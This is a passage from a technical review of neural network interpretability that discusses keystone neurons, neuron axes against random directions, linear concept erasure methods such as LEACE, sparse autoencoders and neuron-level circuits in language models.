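|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons deleted | 90 | 126 | 96 |
| Mathematics score, intact | 0.496 | 0.942 | 0.438 |
| Keystone neurons deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random neurons deleted | 0.486 | 0.638 | 0.440 |
| Perplexity, intact | 11.8 | 15.7 | 297 |
| Keystone neurons deleted | 522 | 19.5 | 50,938 |
| Random neurons deleted | 11.8 | 17.2 | 255 |

Every model Ji and colleagues tested scored zero on all four capabilities without its keystone neurons. Random deletion usually did little harm, but deleting 126 random neurons from Qwen3-8B lowered its mathematics score by about 30 percentage points. The paper gives no range over random draws, so it is hard to tell whether this drop was typical. In further controls, neither deleting more random neurons nor deleting neurons with large weights reproduced the collapse.

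The damaged models scored exactly zero on MMLU, the general knowledge test. A model that had lost all its knowledge but still picked a letter would score about 25% by guessing, so the damaged models must have stopped producing answers that the test could accept. Qwen3-8B failed every question even though its perplexity rose by only 24%, which means it could still predict ordinary text fairly well.

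The random baselines show that most small sets of neurons are dispensable, but they don't rule out a few indispensable neurons, because a small random set almost never includes one. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 30 of these keystone neurons among 1,245,184, so a random set of 30 has about a 0.07% chance of including any of them.

The two studies also count neurons differently. Ji and colleagues count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, so the term covers more than one coordinate of a layer's output. The percentages in Qin and colleagues' study imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, which has the same layer sizes as Llama 3.1 8B. The number of neurons deleted is therefore a better basis for comparison than their share of the model.

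### Indispensable without carrying a feature

A neuron can be essential to a network even if it carries no information about the input. For example, a probe can learn nothing from a neuron in the residual stream that outputs 100 for every input. But if that value is much larger than those of the other neurons, deleting the neuron increases all their values after normalisation, and every later layer receives inputs unlike those it had during training. All of the model's abilities could then fail together, even though none of them was stored in that neuron.

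Keystone neurons partly fit this description. They have large values that vary little relative to their size, and Ji and colleagues describe them as a "high-throughput backbone" rather than specialised features. In two Qwen models, scaling the keystone neurons' outputs up or down by fairly small amounts caused steep losses. The outputs of random neurons could be scaled over a much wider range without such losses.

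However, the keystone neurons are not simply constants. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues replaced these neurons' values with their averages over a response, or with their values at the first generated token, and all four scores still fell to zero. The averages should have roughly preserved the overall scale, so a change in normalisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Variation that is small relative to a neuron's average can also be large in absolute terms. For example, a neuron with an average of 100 that varies by 2% has a standard deviation of 2, which may exceed the entire range of an ordinary neuron.

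The failure of the averages shows that the model depends on the neurons' values varying from token to token, but this variation may not represent a feature. In the example with dogs, replacing neuron 1 with its average ruined the readout because the neuron's variation had been cancelling the background. Later layers could depend on keystone neurons in a similar way. Training probes on these neurons' values alone could test whether they also carry particular features.

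Deleting a neuron gives better evidence that it carries a feature when the damage is selective. Deleting the French neuron described earlier raised the model's loss on French text and barely changed its loss on other languages. Deleting keystone neurons damages everything at once, so it gives no reason to link them to one feature rather than another.

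## Neurons or directions: rotating the layer and erasing a feature

Deleting a neuron removes one coordinate of a layer, so the result depends on which axes define the coordinates. Suppose neuron 1 outputs 1 for photographs with a dog and 0 for all others, while neuron 2 outputs a random whole number between −100 and 100. The code for dogs is then local to neuron 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₂ − h₁)/√2, and each mixes the dog signal with a random number that is usually much larger. The table shows the best linear probe's accuracy when half the photographs show dogs.

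| Coordinates the probe reads | Neuron axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 100% | 50.2% |
| Second only | 50% | 50.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The rotation turns a local code into a distributed one, but a probe on the whole layer again loses no accuracy. Its weights change from (1, 0) on the neurons to (1/√2, −1/√2) on u and v. An L2 penalty stays the same because the squared weights still sum to 1, but an L1 penalty increases because the sum of the absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41.

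To show that the neuron axes are special, an experiment has to measure something that depends on the axes, then measure it again after a random rotation. If the result stays the same, the neurons are only one set of axes among many.

### Neurons against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the first well-known comparison of single neurons with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked at the images that most strongly activated single neurons in the later layers of image classifiers, and at those that scored highest along random directions in the same layers. They found no distinction between the two sets and suggested that the whole space, rather than the individual neuron, carries the meaning. But they judged the images by eye, and late layers tend to group images of the same class together, so the top images along almost any direction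 may resemble one another.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement. Network dissection marks the parts of each image where a neuron is strongly active and compares them with regions that people have labelled with concepts. The score for each concept is the area where the marked parts and labelled regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. A neuron counts as a detector of a concept if its score for that concept is high enough.

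The test was to randomly rotate a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and score the new coordinates in the same way. Interpretability fell significantly in both networks tested. If interpretable directions were common, the rotation would have replaced one set of detectors with another of about the same size. For most of the concepts compared, the best single neuron also matched the concept better than the best rotated coordinate did.

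A rotation can be undone exactly, so lost information can't explain the fall. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison, and it favours the neurons. But it shows only that they are better axes than random ones, and other axes might be better still.

### Why a nonlinearity favours the neuron axes

ReLU depends on the neuron axes because it acts on each neuron separately. It leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, which no weighted sum can do.

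ReLU does almost nothing useful along a random direction, which gives about half the neurons positive weights and half negative ones. If we move a layer that starts at zero by 1 along this direction, the first half of the neurons pass their values on and the second half output zero. If we move it by −1, the second half pass their values on and the first half output zero. The outputs along the direction are about 0.5 and −0.5 respectively, so ReLU has only halved the signal and moved some of it into other directions. Lining a feature up with a neuron therefore helps a network compute a nonlinear function of that feature.

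This pressure doesn't force a local code. If a direction gives every neuron a positive weight, ReLU acts on it just as it acts on a single neuron. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, is nearly a straight line for small inputs. A signal of size 1 spread evenly over 100 neurons gives each of them only 0.1, and the outputs for +1 and −1, measured along the same direction, are 0.54 and −0.46. In a single neuron, they would be 0.84 and −0.16. Making the spread signal ten times as large restores the single-neuron shape, but a larger signal also interferes more with other features.

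### Random neurons against random projections

Comparing random subsets of neurons with random projections is another way to test whether the neuron axes matter. A random projection replaces a layer with k weighted sums of all its neurons, with weights drawn from a normal distribution. An unpenalised probe scores exactly as well on these sums as it would on k coordinates of a randomly rotated layer. If the neuron axes were like any others, the probe should score about the same on k random neurons as on k random sums.

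Nanda and colleagues made this comparison on an ordinary ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one, repeating it with five random seeds. Random neurons did significantly better in both networks.

The low-rank account does not predict this. If a layer uses only r dimensions, any k ≥ r random projections almost certainly capture all of them. Random neurons can miss some unless the coherence is low, so projections should do at least as well as neurons in such a layer.

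Neurons could have a real advantage over random projections if variation unrelated to the task is concentrated in particular neurons. Suppose 200 of a layer's 2,048 neurons vary greatly for reasons unrelated to dogs, and each of the other 1,848 carries faint evidence of a dog (μ/σ = 0.1) with independent noise. A random 410 neurons include about 370 useful ones, and the probe can give the rest zero weight. Each of 410 random projections, however, includes all 200 high-variance neurons. Cancelling their variation leaves the probe with the equivalent of only 210 useful neurons, and its accuracy is about 77%, compared with 83% for the random neurons.

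The gap could also come from how the probe was trained. Nanda and colleagues normalised their projection matrix, but projecting a layer still changes the size and correlations of the values the probe receives. A fixed penalty can worsen a probe's performance when those values are small, as it did with the untrained image network described earlier, and correlated inputs can slow training. Their result could reflect these effects or a real advantage. Rescaling every coordinate and tuning the penalty separately for neurons and projections would help distinguish them.

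In *Do We Really Need All Those Dimensions?*, Inkiriwang, Bölücü and colleagues (2025) shortened GloVe, BERT and E5 text embeddings by 25%, 50% and 75%, and describe random projection as "consistently effective". They compared it with principal components and four other methods that also build new coordinates, but not with random neurons. Random projection could beat all five and still lose to random neurons, so this doesn't conflict with the previous result.

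The two studies also used different measures. Nanda and colleagues scored the accuracy of new probes, whereas Inkiriwang and colleagues based their recommendation on how well the shortened vectors preserved the structure of the originals, such as the distances between texts and which texts were neighbours. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances, but tasks do not always need this. For E5, the correlation between task scores and a standard measure of overall distance distortion was only 0.17 to 0.32, though measures of preserved neighbours correlated much more strongly with scores on every task except clustering.

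The data might matter too. ResNet50's last hidden layer comes straight after a ReLU and an averaging step, while the embeddings of BERT and E5 come from the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes might matter less in text embeddings. Even there they aren't arbitrary, because Inkiriwang and colleagues found that one to three of E5's dimensions dominated the cosine similarity between texts, although a classifier gave those dimensions little weight. Neither study identifies why neurons beat projections in ResNet50. Comparing both methods on the same text embeddings, with the same carefully tuned probe, would show whether the advantage extends to text.

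### Erasing a feature from every neuron at once

Erasure methods avoid the choice of axes by removing directions instead of neurons. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. The method trains a linear probe for a feature, takes its weights w and removes that direction from every representation:

h′ = h − w(w·h)/‖w‖²

The old probe now gives every input the same score. A new probe might still detect the feature along another direction, so the method trains one on h′, removes its direction as well, and repeats until new probes do no better than guessing.

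In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used this method to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on. They erased a property such as part of speech from the model's representations, ran the rest of the model on the edited values and measured how much worse it predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much erasing that property worsened the model's predictions, which supports the distinction between information that is present and information that the network uses.

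In a redundant layer, erasing a feature's direction removes the feature more thoroughly than deleting a few neurons. In the six-neuron code with copies, a probe can still detect the dog after four neurons are deleted. Erasing the dog direction removes the feature from all six neurons at once, leaving no copy that a linear readout could use.

The method can take more rounds than the number of directions that the feature occupies. Suppose a dog raises each of two neurons by 1, and independent noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in neuron 1 and 0.5 in neuron 2. The class averages differ along a single direction, (1, 1). The best probe relies more on the less noisy neuron, with weights (4, 1), and is right 98.7% of the time. After the method removes (4, 1), the averages still differ along the remaining direction, and a second probe is right 77% of the time. The second round deletes everything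 that remains in the two neurons. If the noise had been equal, the first probe would have had weights of (1, 1) and one round would have been enough.

### Why one direction is enough for a yes-or-no feature

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that erasure succeeds exactly when every class has the same average representation. Success means that no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, than it could by ignoring its input.

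One half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a probe's average loss over a class is at least as large as its loss at the class's average score. If the classes have equal average representations, they also have equal average scores, so the probe can't have a lower average loss than a constant predictor that gives every input that score.

For a yes-or-no feature, it is enough to remove the difference Δ between the two class averages. LEACE does this with

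h′ = h − Δ · [u·(h − m)] / (u·Δ), where u = Σ⁻¹Δ

Here m is the average of all the representations and Σ is their covariance matrix. When the classes vary in the same way, u is the best direction for a linear probe of the feature. The edit measures the feature along u and subtracts the result along Δ. Every change is therefore a multiple of Δ, which makes the edit rank-one. Of all the linear edits that make the class averages equal, this one changes the representations least in mean squared distance.

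In the example with unequal noise, u is proportional to (4, 1) and Δ is (1, 1). LEACE computes (4h₁ + h₂)/5, subtracts its average, and subtracts the result from both neurons. This leaves the difference between the neurons unchanged, and that difference contains only noise. Iterative nullspace projection both reads and subtracts along (4, 1), so it left part of Δ behind and needed a second round.

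Erasing a feature with c classes requires removing at most c − 1 directions, because its class averages differ along at most that many. The two averages of a yes-or-no feature differ along only one direction. If nullspace projection takes 30 rounds to erase such a feature, 29 of them reflect the shape of the noise, errors in fitting the probes or differences in how the classes vary.

The number of rounds doesn't show how many neurons carry the feature either. If all neurons have equal and independent noise, a feature in one neuron and a feature spread evenly over 2,048 both disappear after one ideal round. The procedure works the same way after the layer is rotated, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Measuring how widely the direction Δ is spread requires looking at its entries neuron by neuron, for instance by computing its coherence.

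Making the class averages equal doesn't necessarily erase all information about the class. Suppose one class always has the value 0, while the other has the value −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. Yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of inputs correctly if the classes are equally common. A nonlinear layer could also turn the remaining differences back into a feature that a linear probe can detect. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied their edit at every layer of a language model in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

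### Dictionaries of learned directions

The neurons or a random rotation of them may not be the best axes for describing a layer. If the layer stores features in superposition, it has more feature directions than neurons, and no rotation can provide that many axes. Sparse autoencoders learn a longer list of directions from data. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces them to work in the 1990s by Olshausen and Field, who represented natural signals as combinations of a few elements from an oversized dictionary.

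A sparse autoencoder has two steps:

a = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first turns the representation h into a longer list a, whose entries are called latents. The second rebuilds the representation as a sum of directions, one for each active latent. A common version of training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The penalty keeps most latents at zero for any one input. A feature can then be localised to a few latents even though its direction spreads over many neurons. Training uses no labels, so researchers interpret each latent afterwards from the inputs that activate it.

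In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) revised the human study described earlier, *Local vs distributed representations*, and again found learned directions easier to interpret than neurons. They learned their dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation, a simpler relative of the sparse autoencoder in which the amounts and the entries of each direction are all zero or positive.

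The revised study had 481 participants. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction and nine that did not. Participants chose between two new images, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Network and design | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
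| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the original design, participants could answer correctly without recognising what the neuron responds to, for example when the activating images all showed fish and the contrasting ones all showed dogs. To reduce this problem, Colin and colleagues created the matched design, which takes contrasting images from the same or related categories. This widened the gap in ResNet50 from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, but after looking through the trials, they judged that it had only partly solved the problem.

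The comparison may still favour the learned directions. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took its 300 most activating images, learned ten directions from them and kept the one that was most often the strongest. The neuron was not selected in this way. They also did not include random directions, so the study doesn't bear on the older question of whether neurons are better than random directions.

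They scored how concentrated the learned directions were, from 0 for a perfectly even spread over neurons to 1 for a single neuron. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. A direction spread equally over roughly 40% of a layer's neurons would score 0.40, and one spread equally over about a third would score 0.45. This points to distributed codes, although a factorisation into only ten directions per neuron tends to produce broad patterns.

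Latents that are easier to interpret do not necessarily make better probes. An autoencoder's latents are functions of h, so they can't contain information that the layer lacks, but a latent that already matched the feature could help a probe learn from fewer or worse examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with training data that was scarce, unbalanced, partly mislabelled or different from the test data. Probes on latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries.

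### Circuits built from neurons

Researchers also use latents to trace how a model computes an answer. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Researchers had mostly built fine-grained circuits from latents because they assumed a circuit of neurons would be far too large.

Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with subject–verb agreement, the choice between words such as "is" and "are". The model's score was the difference between its outputs for the correct and the incorrect verb form. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this score, kept the top k and replaced all others with their averages. They then calculated

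faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after replacing the circuit and keeping everything else, and it should be 0.

About 200 neurons in the feed-forward layers came close to perfect on both measures. A circuit of autoencoder latents needed about the same number of latents. The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, though the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two of the 200.

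The completeness result is the most relevant to redundancy. When those 200 neurons were set to their average values, the remaining feed-forward neurons contributed little to the model's choice of verb form. Many other neurons in these layers may well encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and a new probe could find that information, but the model's own weights made little use of it. However, the tests covered only four sentence templates, with 40 held-out pairs of sentences for each.

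One of the two choices that made the neurons look sparse was where to measure the feed-forward layer. Earlier work had used the layer's output after its last weight matrix, just before it enters the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the values before that matrix, just after the nonlinear step, and needed circuits about a hundredth of the size. This fits the argument that elementwise nonlinearities favour the neuron axes. This comparison isn't a pure rotation test, because the matrix also reduces 14,336 values to 4,096. Randomly rotating the values before the matrix would be a cleaner control.

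The second choice was the method for estimating influence. With integrated gradients, a standard method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents. RelP, a newer method, removed this difference. Part of the latents' apparent advantage had therefore come from ranking the neurons poorly, which can also mislead sparse probing.

Single neurons also had visible effects. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state by scaling one neuron up or down.

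A circuit that works on average could still consist of different neurons for different inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the most influential 10% of neurons as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the neurons that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They then measured how much accuracy each task lost when they set its own circuit to zero, and compared this with the loss when they set the other tasks' circuits to zero instead. They repeated everything with larger parts of the model (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks). The table gives results for two ways of estimating influence, first integrated gradients and then RelP.

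| | Heads and blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from deleting a task's own circuit | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

The large parts of the network that a task needs recur from example to example, but they are much the same for every task. Most of the neurons in a circuit change from one example to the next, but the few that recur within a task matter far more to it than the neurons that recur in other tasks do.

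The figure of about 4% and the finding that 200 neurons are enough for a task can both be true, because low reuse doesn't rule out a small stable core. In these models, 10% of the neurons is between about 22,900 and 35,000. If the same 200 neurons appeared in every circuit of that size and nothing else recurred, they would make up less than 1% of each. Li and Subramani also tried circuits of 1% to 30% of the neurons, and at every size, reuse was much lower for neurons than for the larger parts.

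Some of the variation comes from the measurement. For the same task, the neuron circuits found by the two methods shared only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either. Contrary to the overall pattern, deleting the neuron circuit for working out which of two named people receives something left accuracy on that task unchanged. Other neurons may have taken over, or the methods may have picked the wrong ones.

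In Gemma-2-2B, the one model in which Li and Subramani tried autoencoder latents, circuits of latents recurred only slightly more consistently than circuits of neurons. The two kinds of circuit were about equally specific, with an extra loss of 28.3% of the original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons.
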